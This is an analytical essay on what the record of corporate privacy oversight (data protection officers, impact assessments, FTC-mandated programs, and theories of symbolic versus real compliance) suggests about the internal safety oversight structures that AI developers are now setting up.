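# What corporate privacy programs predict for internal AI safety oversight

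## How privacy oversight roles arose and what AI developers are copying

Corporate privacy oversight is the work of checking how a company handles personal data, done by its own staff and outsiders it hires. Some countries require companies to appoint an officer for this work. Elsewhere, companies created the posts themselves, often under pressure from a regulator or the press. The officers advise on new products, train staff and deal with regulators. Much of their work is recorded in documents, especially assessments of how a new system could affect the people whose data it uses. The oldest of these arrangements date back to West Germany in the 1970s.

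The companies that train the most capable AI models are now building similar functions for safety, with responsible officers, monitoring teams, board committees and hired auditors. Most of these functions are only a few years old, so there is little evidence of how well they work. Privacy programs have a longer record, which researchers have studied through interviews, surveys, enforcement files and statistics. If the two kinds of oversight are similar enough, that record can give an early indication of whether such roles catch real problems or come to produce mostly paperwork.

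### From German companies to American orders

The oldest of these roles, the data protection officer (DPO), took its lasting form in West Germany's Federal Data Protection Act of 1977. A company had to appoint a DPO once at least five employees regularly worked on the automated processing of personal data. The DPO reported directly to management but took no instructions from it on data protection, and the company could not penalize the DPO for doing the job. Companies therefore supervised themselves day to day, and state authorities intervened mainly in response to complaints. A legal commentary, *Data Protection Officer (Articles 37-39 GDPR)*, still describes the DPO as an instrument of self-monitoring.

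The United States had no such law, and still has none outside a few sectors such as health care. Around 2000, American companies began voluntarily naming chief privacy officers (CPOs); IBM appointed Harriet Pearson in 2000. A CPO is an executive who runs the company's privacy work, which includes writing policies, reviewing products and answering regulators. The company's leadership picks the CPO, sets the budget and can end the appointment at any time. A CPO's legal position is very different from a DPO's, although writers often treat the two titles as names for one job. A CPO usually has no statutory protection, but the chief executive may grant a CPO real authority over products, which allows the CPO to do things that a DPO cannot.

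Corporate privacy jobs gained much higher status in about two decades. Solove, a law professor who also runs a privacy training business, interviewed the Berkeley scholars Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan about their 2015 book on corporate privacy. They told him that two decades earlier, low-level managers without influence had handled privacy, and companies had no policies in important areas and did not follow the ones they had. By the time of the book, the leading American and German firms had high-status privacy chiefs with access to the board, while firms in France, Spain and Britain lagged behind. Bamberger and Mulligan's earlier article on the United States, *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, linked the change to outside pressure from privacy advocates, the market, the media, and a federal agency that had made itself a privacy regulator. For that article they interviewed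 chief privacy officers whom peers had named as industry leaders, so it describes the top of the profession and probably not the typical privacy officer.

For its own agencies the US government chose a document. Section 208 of the E-Government Act of 2002 requires a federal agency to carry out a privacy impact assessment (PIA) before it develops or buys an information system that handles data about identifiable people. Agency staff write it. They set out what information the system will collect, why the agency wants it, who else will receive it and how the agency will secure it. A senior official, normally the chief information officer, reviews the result, and the agency publishes it where practicable. The Act makes the assessment a condition of going ahead, but it does not make a favorable assessment one. An agency that accurately describes a serious privacy risk has met the requirement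 and may build the system. (Many companies also write PIAs, mostly because their own policies call for them.)

The federal agency Bamberger and Mulligan meant is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. In 2011 it settled a case against Google over Buzz, a social network launched inside Google's email service the year before. The FTC alleged that Google had broken its privacy promises to email users. This was the first FTC settlement that required a company to run a comprehensive privacy program, and a similar settlement with Facebook followed.

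A privacy program mandated by such an order is a system of internal controls. The company must put named employees in charge of the program and look for foreseeable privacy risks in new and existing products. It must then design controls against those risks, test them and adjust them as the business changes. The order typically runs for 20 years. Every two years an outside firm, the assessor, reviews the program and reports whether the controls work well enough to give reasonable assurance that the company is protecting privacy. The company designs the controls that the assessor tests, and it also selects and pays the assessor, although FTC staff must approve the choice. The assessor cannot stop a launch, order a change to a product or impose a fine. If the company breaks the order, the government can seek penalties in court.

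### What the GDPR requires

The European Union put the officer and the document into one law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It has applied to companies and public bodies since May 2018. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's privacy regulators, noted in *Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024) that some member states already had an equivalent of the data protection officer (DPO) before the GDPR, and that an earlier regulation had required the EU's own institutions to appoint DPOs. Many national laws, however, had not required them.

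Under Article 37, every public body must appoint a DPO, except courts in their judicial work. A company must appoint one if its core activities require it to monitor people regularly, systematically and on a large scale, as a business that tracks internet users for advertising does. It must also appoint one if those activities consist of handling sensitive data, such as health records or criminal convictions, on a large scale. A factory that keeps ordinary records on its staff and customers would usually not need a DPO, however big it is. The DPO must have expert knowledge of data protection but can be an outside contractor, and a corporate group can share one DPO among its companies.

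Article 38 contains most of what makes the position unusual. The company must involve the DPO "properly and in a timely manner" in every issue that concerns personal data, so it can't wait until a product is about to launch. It must also provide the necessary resources and access to the data and the operations that use them. Nobody in the company may instruct the DPO on how to carry out the tasks, and the company may not dismiss or penalize the officer for performing them, though it may dismiss a DPO for other reasons. The DPO reports directly to the highest level of management. A DPO may hold a second job in the company, but not one that creates a conflict of interests. A head of marketing, for instance, would have to check his or her own decisions.

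The tasks listed in Article 39 make the role weaker than its protections suggest. The DPO informs and advises the company, monitors its compliance (including training and audits), advises on impact assessments when the company asks, and acts as the regulator's contact. The list doesn't include the power to stop anything. A DPO who believes that a product is unlawful can tell the board, but the board can still launch it. Articles 37 to 39 don't require the company to follow the DPO's advice or even to answer it. *Data Protection Officer (Articles 37-39 GDPR)* points out that the company, not the DPO, is responsible for the outcome.

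A DPO can advise but cannot veto. The officer has access to the data, to the top of the company, and to the regulator, whom Article 39 allows the DPO to consult on any matter "where appropriate". The DPO can hardly go to the press, because Article 38 also binds the officer to secrecy. The DPO's influence therefore depends on whether managers listen, and on how much they fear the regulator if they don't. *Guidelines on Data Protection Officers (‘DPOs’)*, the EU guidance from WP29 (the EDPB's predecessor), calls the appointment "a first step" and adds that the officer also needs enough autonomy and resources to do the work.

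The GDPR's version of the PIA is the data protection impact assessment (DPIA). In Article 35 the European Parliament and Council required one wherever the use of personal data, particularly with new technology, is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. Three cases always qualify:

- extensive automated evaluation of people, including profiling, that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on them
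- large-scale use of sensitive data
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible place

National regulators add lists of further cases that require a DPIA. The company writes the DPIA before the processing begins and must seek the advice of its DPO if it has one. It must at least describe the planned processing and its purposes, judge whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes, assess the risks to the people concerned and set out measures against those risks. Where appropriate, it should also ask those people or their representatives for their views. If the risk later changes, the company must check whether practice still matches the assessment. The article does not require companies to publish DPIAs, so most remain internal and are much harder to study than the American agencies' PIAs.

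Neither a DPO nor a DPIA can block a project, but the regulator can. Under Article 36, a company must consult the regulator before starting a project if its DPIA indicates a high risk that it has not mitigated. The regulator then has eight weeks, or fourteen in complex cases, to give written advice if it thinks the plan would break the law, and it may use any of its other powers, including a ban. But the duty to consult depends on the company's own assessment, so a company that rates the remaining risk as moderate doesn't have to consult anyone. The company also makes the first judgment on whether it needs a DPO and whether a project needs a DPIA. Regulators that discover a wrong judgment can fine the company up to 10 million euros or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

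### Spread, and a retreat in Germany

The GDPR spread the DPO role from a handful of countries across Europe. By 2023 more than 700,000 organizations in the European Economic Area had registered DPOs, according to research by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) that the EDPB cites. In their interview with Solove, Bamberger and Mulligan had earlier passed on an estimate that the regulation would create 20,000 privacy posts in Europe within three years. The first figure is for organizations and the second is for people, and a single DPO can serve many organizations. Still, the size of the gap suggests that much of the work went to shared, external or part-time officers. Registration proves only that an organization appointed a DPO, not what the officer did afterwards or was able to do.

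Germany is preparing to cut the role back. Its national law goes further than the GDPR by requiring a company to have a DPO once 20 people constantly work on automated processing, or at any headcount if its processing requires a DPIA. On 4 December 2025 the chancellor and the heads of the state governments decided to drop this extra duty. The interior ministry has since put the change into a draft law on administrative procedure, to take effect on 1 January 2028. The German law blog de lege data reported this in *Bürokratieabbau per Hintertür* (2026) ("cutting red tape by the back door"), which objects that companies would lose an officer but keep every other obligation, so in case of doubt the boss would have to do the work. The draft would also limit the special protection against dismissal to DPOs required by EU law. At EU level, a pending bill would streamline DPIAs, according to the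 European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*.

*Die Rolle der Datenschutzbeauftragten (DSB) stärken* ("strengthen the role of data protection officers"), a 2025 statement from the German officers' professional association, BvD, made much the same case as the blog. It predicted that many small and mid-sized firms would do without a DPO, who is often their only expert on data security, and that protection would get worse. BvD has its members' livelihoods to defend, so its forecast deserves some skepticism. The statement's lack of evidence is more telling. BvD complains that nobody has shown that abolishing DPOs reduces bureaucracy, which may well be right, but it gives no figures on problems that DPOs found or prevented, even though Germany has had the role for almost fifty years.

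### What AI developers are building

Internal AI oversight consists of the people and bodies inside an AI developer whose job is to find safety problems and get them acted on. Some developers have a responsible officer. Anthropic created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer in 2023 to oversee its frontier safety framework, a published document that sets out which model risks a developer tests for, what safeguards apply and who decides. Other staff test models before release or monitor them in use. A developer may also have a board committee, such as the Safety and Security Committee that OpenAI's board formed in 2024, and some bring in outside evaluators. Most of these roles have a counterpart in privacy. The responsible officer resembles a CPO more than a DPO, since the company defines the post and no law like Article 38 protects whoever holds it.

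In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised the White House that they would set up internal controls and submit to outside audits. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord has four layers: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that hears from all of them. This structure resembles the FTC's orders, which also have a hired outsider test the company's own controls. The accord is more ambitious than the GDPR in one respect, because the internal team must check that the company fixes the problems identified, while a DPO only has to advise and monitor. The large difference from the FTC's orders is that they are legally binding. Duball, in *White House, major AI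 developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism in the announcement. The companies have since agreed on dates, the first of them 31 December 2026, but the pledges remain voluntary, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

### Catching a problem or ticking a box

Suppose a company wants its new app to upload every user's address book by default. For its DPO to prevent this, four things have to happen. The plan must reach the DPO while the company can still change it. The DPO must recognize that the people in the address books never agreed to this. The DPO must then report the problem to someone with the authority to hold the launch. Finally, the company must drop the upload, or at least ask users first and limit what it keeps.

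Oversight can fail at any of these steps, and the paperwork may still look good. If the app team mentions the upload in one vague line of a DPIA, the company can still show that it completed one. If the DPO objects and the product chief launches anyway, the file looks even better, because it shows that the company identified a risk and received expert advice. Checkbox compliance, which scholars tend to call symbolic compliance, means having policies, roles and records that look like obedience to a law without changing the conduct the law targets. Someone who sees only the documents often can't tell it from real compliance.

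It is sometimes hard to tell whether oversight changed a decision. An engineer who expects the DPO to object may never propose the upload, in which case oversight worked but left no record. Or the company may drop the upload after the DPO's advice when it would have dropped it anyway because testers hated it. Public evidence is also skewed, since a data leak or a fine makes the news and a feature dropped in a meeting does not. Counting officers, assessments or audit reports doesn't solve these problems, because the counts don't show whether the company would have made the same decision without the overseer. That is harder to observe, but it is what matters in each case from the privacy record and, later, from AI developers.

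## Theories of why internal oversight works or becomes symbolic

Outsiders can rarely see what a company would have decided without its overseer, so it helps to know in advance what success and failure would look like. Research on American civil rights law describes how companies built compliance offices and courts came to accept the offices' existence as proof of compliance. Research on food safety, chemical plants and pollution is more hopeful, arguing that making companies plan and monitor their own work can succeed where fixed rules can't, as long as someone outside can check.

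### How company policies became the law

The sociologist Lauren Edelman (2016), in *Working Law*, gave the civil rights story a name, legal endogeneity. It means that the content of a law comes partly from the organizations the law is trying to control. Her question, as Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law’s False Promise*, retells it, was why so much inequality by race and sex persisted in American workplaces fifty years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. (Waldman, a law professor, thinks privacy law is going the same way.)

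The process starts with a vague law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate, but it doesn't define discrimination or specify how a court should recognize it. It is closer to an instruction to drive safely than to a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, which leaves a driver little to interpret.

Personnel managers and company lawyers had the job of telling employers what such a law required, and they framed it as a risk of being sued. This is a natural way for a company lawyer to think, but it shifts the goal to doing well in court. An employer can improve its chances there without hiring or promoting anyone differently.

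To reduce that risk, companies wrote anti-discrimination policies, opened equal-opportunity offices, set up grievance procedures and kept detailed records. The professionals who designed these measures shared them with colleagues at other companies, and soon most large employers had similar ones. Some of these measures helped, since a written policy can be a first step toward changing a company's habits. But a company can also appoint a diversity officer and give her no power, or run a review board that rejects every claim.

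Once the structures exist, people apply the law through them day to day. Edelman called this managerialization. A woman who believes she lost a promotion because of her sex goes to the diversity officer before a judge. The officer may ask her for proof and pass the claim to an internal review team, and the company's lawyers get involved. The procedure resembles a court's but has few of its protections, and the people who interpret the law work for the employer.

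If an employee sues anyway, the employer uses its internal structures as a defense. The two sides then argue mostly about whether the employer had a good complaint procedure and whether the employee used it, and much less about whether the employer discriminated. Other employees never sue because the internal process discourages them.

In the last stage, courts defer to these structures. Judges at first only mention that the employer has a policy or a grievance procedure. Later they treat it as evidence that the company didn't discriminate, and eventually some accept its mere presence as enough to show this. The Supreme Court encouraged this deference in two harassment cases. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), it held that having a grievance procedure didn't by itself protect an employer from liability, but suggested that a better procedure might have helped. In *Faragher v. City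 of Boca Raton* (1998), it turned that suggestion into a formal defense. An employer can use the defense if it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedures it provided. Each such ruling gives other employers a reason to copy the structure, so the process repeats.

Deference is the stage with the best evidence. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger, Eliason and colleagues, 2011) analyzed a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Trained law students coded how the judge in each opinion treated 45 types of company structure. They counted deference when a judge took a structure as evidence that the employer hadn't discriminated, without examining whether the structure worked or despite strong evidence that it didn't. In the district courts, deference appeared in 20% to 30% of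 opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in over 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, it rose from none before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s. Judges were most likely to defer when the employee lacked clout and when they had to rule on something nobody can observe directly, such as an employer's motive.

In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), a woman sued over harassment by her supervisor. Her employer's policy told employees to report harassment to their immediate supervisor, in her case the man she accused, and didn't promise to protect them from retaliation. The court acknowledged the flaw in the reporting procedure but still ruled for the employer, reasoning that "any reasonable policy will do." It dismissed her fear of retaliation as unsupported.

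Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, used the same sample to study who won. For each structure that a judge accepted without scrutiny, the employee's odds of winning anything were about two-thirds lower, nearly the same drop as for a structure that the judge had examined and found adequate. Judges may decide for the employer first and cite the policy afterwards, and written opinions can't rule this out. But the link was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise favored employees more, so conservative judges looking for an excuse can't be the whole explanation. Whatever the judges' reasons, employers who read the opinions learn that an untested policy will protect them.

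All of this evidence comes from courts, and most complaints never lead to a judicial opinion, so it doesn't show that most of the policies were useless inside the companies. Krieger and colleagues cite earlier research which found that diversity training and networking programs did little for women and minorities, while agreements with the government that contained hiring or promotion goals and timetables increased the number of women and minority managers. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's book, also objects that managerialization isn't always harmful. The theory is therefore best read as describing oversight when nobody holds the company to a result.

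### The case for making companies plan

For many hazards, though, a regulator can't simply demand a result. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) compares three ways to regulate a company. The regulator can prescribe equipment or methods, which suits an industry whose plants are alike and change slowly. It can set a result, such as a limit on emissions, if inspectors can measure that result cheaply. Or it can make the company analyze its own risks, plan against them and monitor itself. Coglianese and Lazer think the case for this third approach, which they call management-based regulation, is strongest where companies differ widely and the harm is hard to measure. It uses the company's knowledge of its own operations, which is much better than an inspector's.

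American meat inspectors used to look at carcasses and smell them, which doesn't reveal bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to adopt a system known as HACCP. Each plant must list what could contaminate its food at each stage and find the points where it can control the danger. It sets its own limit for each point, monitors it, corrects any breach and keeps records. Privacy impact assessments and the FTC's mandated privacy programs take much the same approach to personal data.

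Whether a company will oversee itself properly depends on what it gains. Coglianese and Lazer model the choice in two stages. Planning costs the company C. Carrying out the plan then brings it a gain M, which can be negative and which it learns only after planning. The regulator can threaten an expected penalty P1 for not planning and another, P2, for planning but not following through. The company will follow through if M > −P2, meaning that any loss from doing so is smaller than the expected penalty. It will plan if E(M) − C > −P1, where E(M) is the gain it expects before planning.

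Some companies would profit from planning but don't expect to, so they don't plan. For them, a duty to plan is enough. Massachusetts took this approach to toxic chemicals, with a law that requires heavy users to write plans for reducing them but doesn't require anyone to follow the plans. In a survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they had identified, though that is a low bar and the facilities were reporting on themselves. Coglianese and Lazer suspect that companies more often lose money both by planning and by following through. In those cases, the regulator has to enforce both.

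Enforcing only the follow-through can backfire, as their example shows. Suppose a company sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a change worth $1 million to it. It will spend up to $100,000 on planning. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a hazard that the regulator will make the company spend $2 million to fix. Planning now has an expected loss of $100,000, so the company is better off not doing it. The GDPR's duty to consult the regulator about high remaining risks gives companies a milder reason not to look too hard. The internal checks on fixes in the AI companies' 2026 accord could have a similar effect.

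Coglianese and Lazer therefore set demanding conditions for cases where the company would rather not follow through. The regulator must be able to see the data behind the plan, have enough expertise to judge whether the plan fits the data, and be able to check what the company does afterwards. Otherwise, they warn, companies may treat planning as "a paper exercise." Using private auditors saves the government money, but an auditor whom the company chooses and pays has some reason to go easy on it. The regulator must then work out whether the company complied and, if it didn't, whether the auditor should have noticed.

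The early record of HACCP shows how hard these conditions are to meet. The Food and Drug Administration, which applied its own version to seafood, could inspect fish processors only once a year and usually looked at a single product line. About half the time that line wasn't running, so the inspector just read the paperwork. Three years into the program, most processors still had plans that broke the rules. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but they could check only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Its two largest inspection offices estimated that reviewing all the plans could take them up to five more years. Coglianese and Lazer also point out that a company can most easily hide the hazards that only its own experts can find, a problem that more inspectors wouldn't solve.

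Coglianese and Nash, who support management-based strategies, write in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that these strategies can bring good results but are unlikely to be reliable enough to become the mainstay of environmental protection.

In *The Open Corporation* (2002), the legal scholar Christine Parker puts more weight on what happens inside the company. She wants regulators to practice meta-regulation, which means regulating how companies regulate themselves, so that the public keeps some democratic control over companies. In Scott's summary, she thinks the law should connect a company's capacity for self-regulation with a commitment to it. A skilled privacy team has the capacity, but it won't achieve much if top management lacks the commitment. Critics fear that this kind of law lets companies avoid any real conflict between profit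 and social values. In *Meta-regulation*, Parker replies that a law that allows this fails her criteria for meta-regulation. Her reply is consistent, but it makes her theory hard to test, because a defender can say that any failed program wasn't meta-regulation.

### What would tell the theories apart

Both theories predict a lot of paperwork, so its volume doesn't show which is right. Coglianese and Lazer recommend management-based regulation where results are hard to measure, but Edelman lists a lack of clear outcome measures among the causes of symbolic compliance, along with ambiguous law and the presence of legal intermediaries. Self-monitoring is therefore most needed where symbolic compliance is hardest to detect, as in privacy and much of AI safety.

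The theories do part ways on what happens over time and what happens under pressure.

| What to look at | Legal endogeneity predicts | Management-based regulation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators and courts, as programs become common | They examine the programs less and accept them more readily | They can keep testing the programs if they have the access and expertise |
| What staff treat as a risk | Lawsuits, fines and bad press for the company | Harm to the people the law protects, if the regulator checks the analysis |
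| A problem that is cheap to fix | The company fixes it if that also lowers its legal risk | The company often fixes it once planning has revealed it |
| A problem that is expensive to fix | Staff document it and the company goes ahead | The company fixes it if the expected penalty is large enough |
| A stricter outside check | Better documents, with little change in conduct | Less harm |

The bottom row is the most useful test. If conduct improves when a competent outsider starts checking, the program had too little supervision, and more should help. If only the documents improve, the outsider is probably checking only documents. A single failed program is much weaker evidence, because Coglianese and Lazer also expect failure wherever the regulator can't check. Supporting Edelman in particular would take evidence that regulators accepted a program they could have examined properly. Jodi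 Short and Michael Toffel have tested statistically when companies' self-regulation is real.

Both theories could also be right about the same company. Its privacy staff might find and fix hundreds of small defects, as Coglianese and Lazer would hope, while its most profitable product goes ahead despite a well-documented objection. An average over all problems would hide this difference.

### Four steps and their arithmetic

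In the address-book example, a problem had to reach the overseer, be recognized, be reported and lead to a changed decision. The theories differ on which of these steps are likely to fail. Edelman's account suggests that staff will recognize mainly the problems that threaten the company, and that reports will seldom change a profitable decision. Coglianese and Lazer expect insiders to be good at recognizing problems, but they worry that the company will avoid looking for them and won't follow through.

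Losses build up across the steps of oversight. Suppose, for illustration, that each step succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others. Of 100 problems, 80 reach the overseer, who recognizes 64 and reports 51. The company fixes 41 (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41), so most problems remain unfixed even though each step works fairly well.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the first three steps succeeds 90% of the time but the company acts on only 30% of reports. It then fixes 22% of problems. If it hired more reviewers and raised recognition from 90% to 99%, the total would rise to 24%. If it gave the overseer more authority and acted on 60% of reports, the total would rise to 44%. Part of that difference comes from assuming a bigger improvement in the last step, but a nine-point improvement there, from 30% to 39%, would still raise the total to 28%.

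Raising one step's success rate by a given amount raises the share of problems fixed by that amount multiplied by the success rates of the other three steps. A percentage point gained at a 30% step therefore adds three times as much as one gained at a 90% step. If a company acts on only 30% of reports, it can't fix more than 30% of problems, however many people it hires for the other steps. But a company may have to give up far more to gain a point of authority than a point of recognition. It can improve recognition by paying more reviewers, while giving an overseer the power to delay a launch may mean losing the launch.

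The weakest part of this calculation is its assumption that the four steps are independent. The same executive may set the launch date, decide what the app team tells the overseer, and hear the overseer's objection. If the product is worth a lot of money, all four steps get harder.

Suppose that a problem must pass four steps to be fixed. Half of all problems are cheap to fix and pass every step, while the other half would delay a valuable product and pass each step only 60% of the time. A test of any one step on a fair sample of problems would show an 80% pass rate. The company would fix 56% of all problems, compared with 41% if every problem had an 80% chance of passing each step. The total is higher because all the cheap problems get fixed, but the company fixes only 13% of the expensive ones (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).

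The figures a company is likely to collect would look even better. Most of the expensive problems drop out before anyone reports them, so management would be acting on about 93% of the reports it received. It could truthfully tell its board that it nearly always follows the overseer's advice. If each step's rate is measured only among the problems that survived the previous step, multiplying the rates gives the correct total of 56% even when the steps aren't independent, but that total doesn't show which problems dropped out.

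Backup checks also help less when reviewers miss problems for the same reasons. If two reviewers each miss 20% of problems independently, 4% get past both. But if half the problems are expensive, and each reviewer catches all the cheap ones but only 60% of the expensive ones, 8% get past both, even though each reviewer still misses 20% overall. And if both work from the same document, and the app team left the address-book upload out of it, both will miss the upload.

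## Interviews with privacy officers, engineers and AI ethics staff

Outsiders never see the meetings and messages that determine whether a plan reaches an overseer and what happens to it then, so researchers have mostly had to ask the people involved. Two long interview projects on privacy reached nearly opposite conclusions. Bamberger and Mulligan spoke mainly with heads of privacy and found that these officers had gained power at the best American and German companies. Waldman also spoke with engineers and software vendors and concluded that this power had little effect on products.

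### Privacy officers with access to the top

The first project began in the United States with Bamberger and Mulligan's 2011 article. *Privacy in Europe* (2013) reported their first results from Germany, Spain and France, and their 2015 book added Britain. By 2013 they had done more than sixty interviews, most in person and some over two hours long. They asked academics, lawyers, regulators, advocates and journalists who the leaders in corporate privacy were, and then interviewed those leaders. They also read organization charts and internal procedures from the leaders' companies, and talked to managers and engineers there who had to carry out the policies.

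Most of the companies were large. The American findings come from just a few people, whom Waldman describes as nine leading privacy professionals at multinational corporations.

Bamberger and Mulligan used a 1994 study of seven American companies by the management scholar H. Jeff Smith as their baseline. Smith had found the missing policies and powerless managers that the two later described to Solove. One manager told him that top executives rarely asked what a new use of data would mean for privacy. The manager said the mid-level staff who worried about it usually didn't know the right answer either and "just try something."

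About fifteen years later, the leading American officers had very different jobs. They treated the law as a minimum because it often didn't cover new products. A new use of old data could be legal and still surprise the people it came from, so the officers tried to work out what customers would expect. They belonged to senior management and spent about half their time with outsiders such as regulators, advocates and other privacy officers. One recalled that the bosses wanted a wonderful privacy program and left the officer to define it.

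All of the companies relied on trained employees inside the business units. One had 20 people who worked only on privacy and 300 more who handled it within their own units. Another had 30 to 40 full-time staff and 400 part-time. Each unit's executives were responsible for its compliance, and a privacy officer who heard of a problem could send in auditors. Under this arrangement, someone trained in privacy would have a good chance of learning about a plan to upload every user's address book while the engineers were still designing the app. It is less clear whether that person could stop the plan.

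Bamberger and Mulligan were surprised to find much the same setup in Germany, where the law was far more detailed and had long required companies to have a data protection officer (DPO). In a small group of leading companies, the DPO was senior, had access to the board and had the support of privacy staff throughout the business. But some German DPOs preferred a central office separate from the product teams, because they thought the law gave them an advisory role.

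One DPO described a board debate about the company's internal rules for sending personal data abroad. The law required the rules only for European data, but the company could apply them to everyone's. Some board members feared that doing more than the law required would hurt the business. The chief executive asked how the company could explain to a customer in Africa that it treated his data with less respect. The DPO remembered this as the start of a real discussion about values. The chief executive's own view seems to have mattered a great deal, and a DPO can't count on having a chief executive who shares it.

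Spanish companies mostly left privacy to a central legal staff, and French companies varied more. In both countries, officers concentrated on registering databases and meeting other formal requirements. Yet German DPOs felt sure that their companies complied with the law, while Spanish and French DPOs often said that full compliance was impossible. A French DPO who knew all the systems thought that the Germans used "compliance" to mean running a sound compliance program, while the others used it to mean meeting every formality. The Germans' confidence is therefore poor evidence that their companies protected people better.

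### How vague law gave officers power

Smith blamed the vagueness of American privacy law for companies' neglect of privacy. Bamberger and Mulligan think the same vagueness later helped make privacy officers powerful.

In their account, how a regulator works determines whether expertise ends up with the regulator or inside companies. French law had relied from the start on licensing and registration, and the regulator kept issuing more detailed guidance on what companies had to file. The Spanish regulator publicly punished companies that broke formal rules. Companies in both countries could learn what to do from the regulator, so they needed someone to do the filing more than they needed an expert. In the United States, the FTC mostly enforced a broad ban on unfair and deceptive practices. German authorities couldn't issue binding regulations and largely gave advice and negotiated. Managers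 in these two countries often couldn't look up whether a new product was acceptable, so they needed an officer who could judge what the regulator and the public would tolerate.

But American law was just as vague in 1994, when Smith found that hardly anyone in authority cared. Outside pressure was what changed afterward. The FTC began holding workshops on internet privacy in 1995, and later investigated companies and publicized its findings. Forty-five states passed laws that made companies tell people when their data had leaked, so lapses that nobody would have noticed became news. Officers could point to these cases when they asked their boards for attention and money.

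Privacy officers also helped one another. One officer said that a request for $500,000 to research a privacy question would fail because nobody outside the profession understood the subject. Companies with bigger programs shared what they had learned, partly because they didn't see privacy as a competitive matter. Spanish and French officers cited the American model when they asked their employers for resources like those their American colleagues had.

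Germany offers a second comparison over time. Companies there had been required to appoint DPOs since 1977, but the officers Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed said that their authority and budgets had grown only recently, after data leaks, fines and bad publicity. The legal duty to have a DPO hadn't changed. German companies also have works councils, elected bodies that represent employees and have a say in how they are monitored. News of a leak spread quickly through these councils, and workers' representatives sat on company boards. A DPO who objected to a product might therefore have allies who didn't report to its managers.

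These two histories are better evidence than the comparison of four countries. In each, the law stayed roughly the same while outside pressure rose, and the officers' standing rose with it. But the evidence consists partly of officers' own explanations for their success, and the internet made personal data far more valuable over the same years, which could also explain their rise. The country comparison is weaker because four cases can't separate the effect of vague rules from the many other differences between the countries. For instance, Americans sue more readily, and German workers have more power inside companies.

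Publicity didn't work everywhere, either. Spanish consumer groups also used data leaks and fines to criticize companies, but the companies thought the groups wanted money or a way to air other grievances, and didn't see the criticism as a reason to change how they handled data. Bamberger and Mulligan doubt that a regulator can get companies to act against their own profits without strong outside groups or a real risk of lawsuits.

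They also say they didn't aim to measure how well any company or country protected privacy. They found officers with rank, staff and access, which would help a problem reach the overseer and then someone with authority. Their interviews contain very little about companies changing or dropping products because an officer objected.

### What engineers and vendors told Waldman

Waldman looked for signs that Edelman's account of civil rights law also fits privacy. In that account, a company's own compliance structures come to count as compliance. He interviewed privacy staff, company lawyers, outside lawyers and vendors of compliance software, and attended trade conferences, webinars and product demonstrations. A related twenty-month project included engineers. He found some of them through earlier interviewees and others at engineering conferences and through mailing lists, so he didn't depend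 on the profession to name its leading figures.

Waldman found that the people who explained privacy law to companies often changed its purpose. The GDPR requires companies to consider the risk to the people whose data they use, but in many of the handbooks, webinars and legal courses he looked at, "risk" meant the company's risk of a fine, a lawsuit or bad press. For example, a privacy officer can apply the rule that a company should collect no more data than it needs by asking which data would hurt customers if it leaked. An officer who thinks only of the company's risk will instead ask how little the company has to give up to avoid a penalty.

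A deputy general counsel from Silicon Valley told Waldman that he had seen many privacy risk programs that were mostly about risks to the organization. Eleven of thirteen compliance professionals agreed with a New York executive who said that the company documented everything to have a log "when someone comes after us." Thirteen is a small sample, and people can keep records to defend themselves and still care about customers. Waldman grants that the threat of a fine of 4% of global revenue gets executives to take privacy seriously, but he objects that a company that has dealt with its own risk may see no reason to go further.

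His list of structures that can turn into mere symbols is long. It includes:

- privacy policies, which would take a person about 244 hours a year to read, by one estimate he cites, and which more than half of surveyed Americans took to mean that a company doesn't share their data
- consent buttons and privacy settings, which give users more choices than they can make with any care
- checklists, templates and automated compliance tools, often bought from vendors (a directory of such vendors grew from 51 companies in 2017 to 192 in 2018)
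- training courses, and privacy offices with no influence on product design
- impact assessments that a company writes mainly to have them on file
- the outside assessments that the FTC orders, such as Google's first one in 2012, which in Waldman's reading relied almost entirely on what Google said about itself

Each of these things can satisfy a lawyer without changing the product, though Waldman doesn't think they are useless in themselves.

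His interviews with engineers come closest to showing what happened to products. A former engineer at Google and Microsoft said that teams had to consult the privacy, legal and marketing departments about a design. A former Google employee remembered a manager saying that privacy had "checked the boxes," so the team could go ahead. Three interviewees had the impression that the privacy staff didn't really want to get in the way. Many engineers also had a narrower idea of privacy than the officers. They thought of it as giving users choices, dealt with it case by case and often put speed and efficiency first.

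This testimony is worrying because the engineers described the reviewers as reluctant to stop anything. Approval alone doesn't show that a review was bad, since the design may have been fine. But if the reviewers were as reluctant as the engineers said, a flawed plan could reach the privacy team in good time and still go ahead unchanged.

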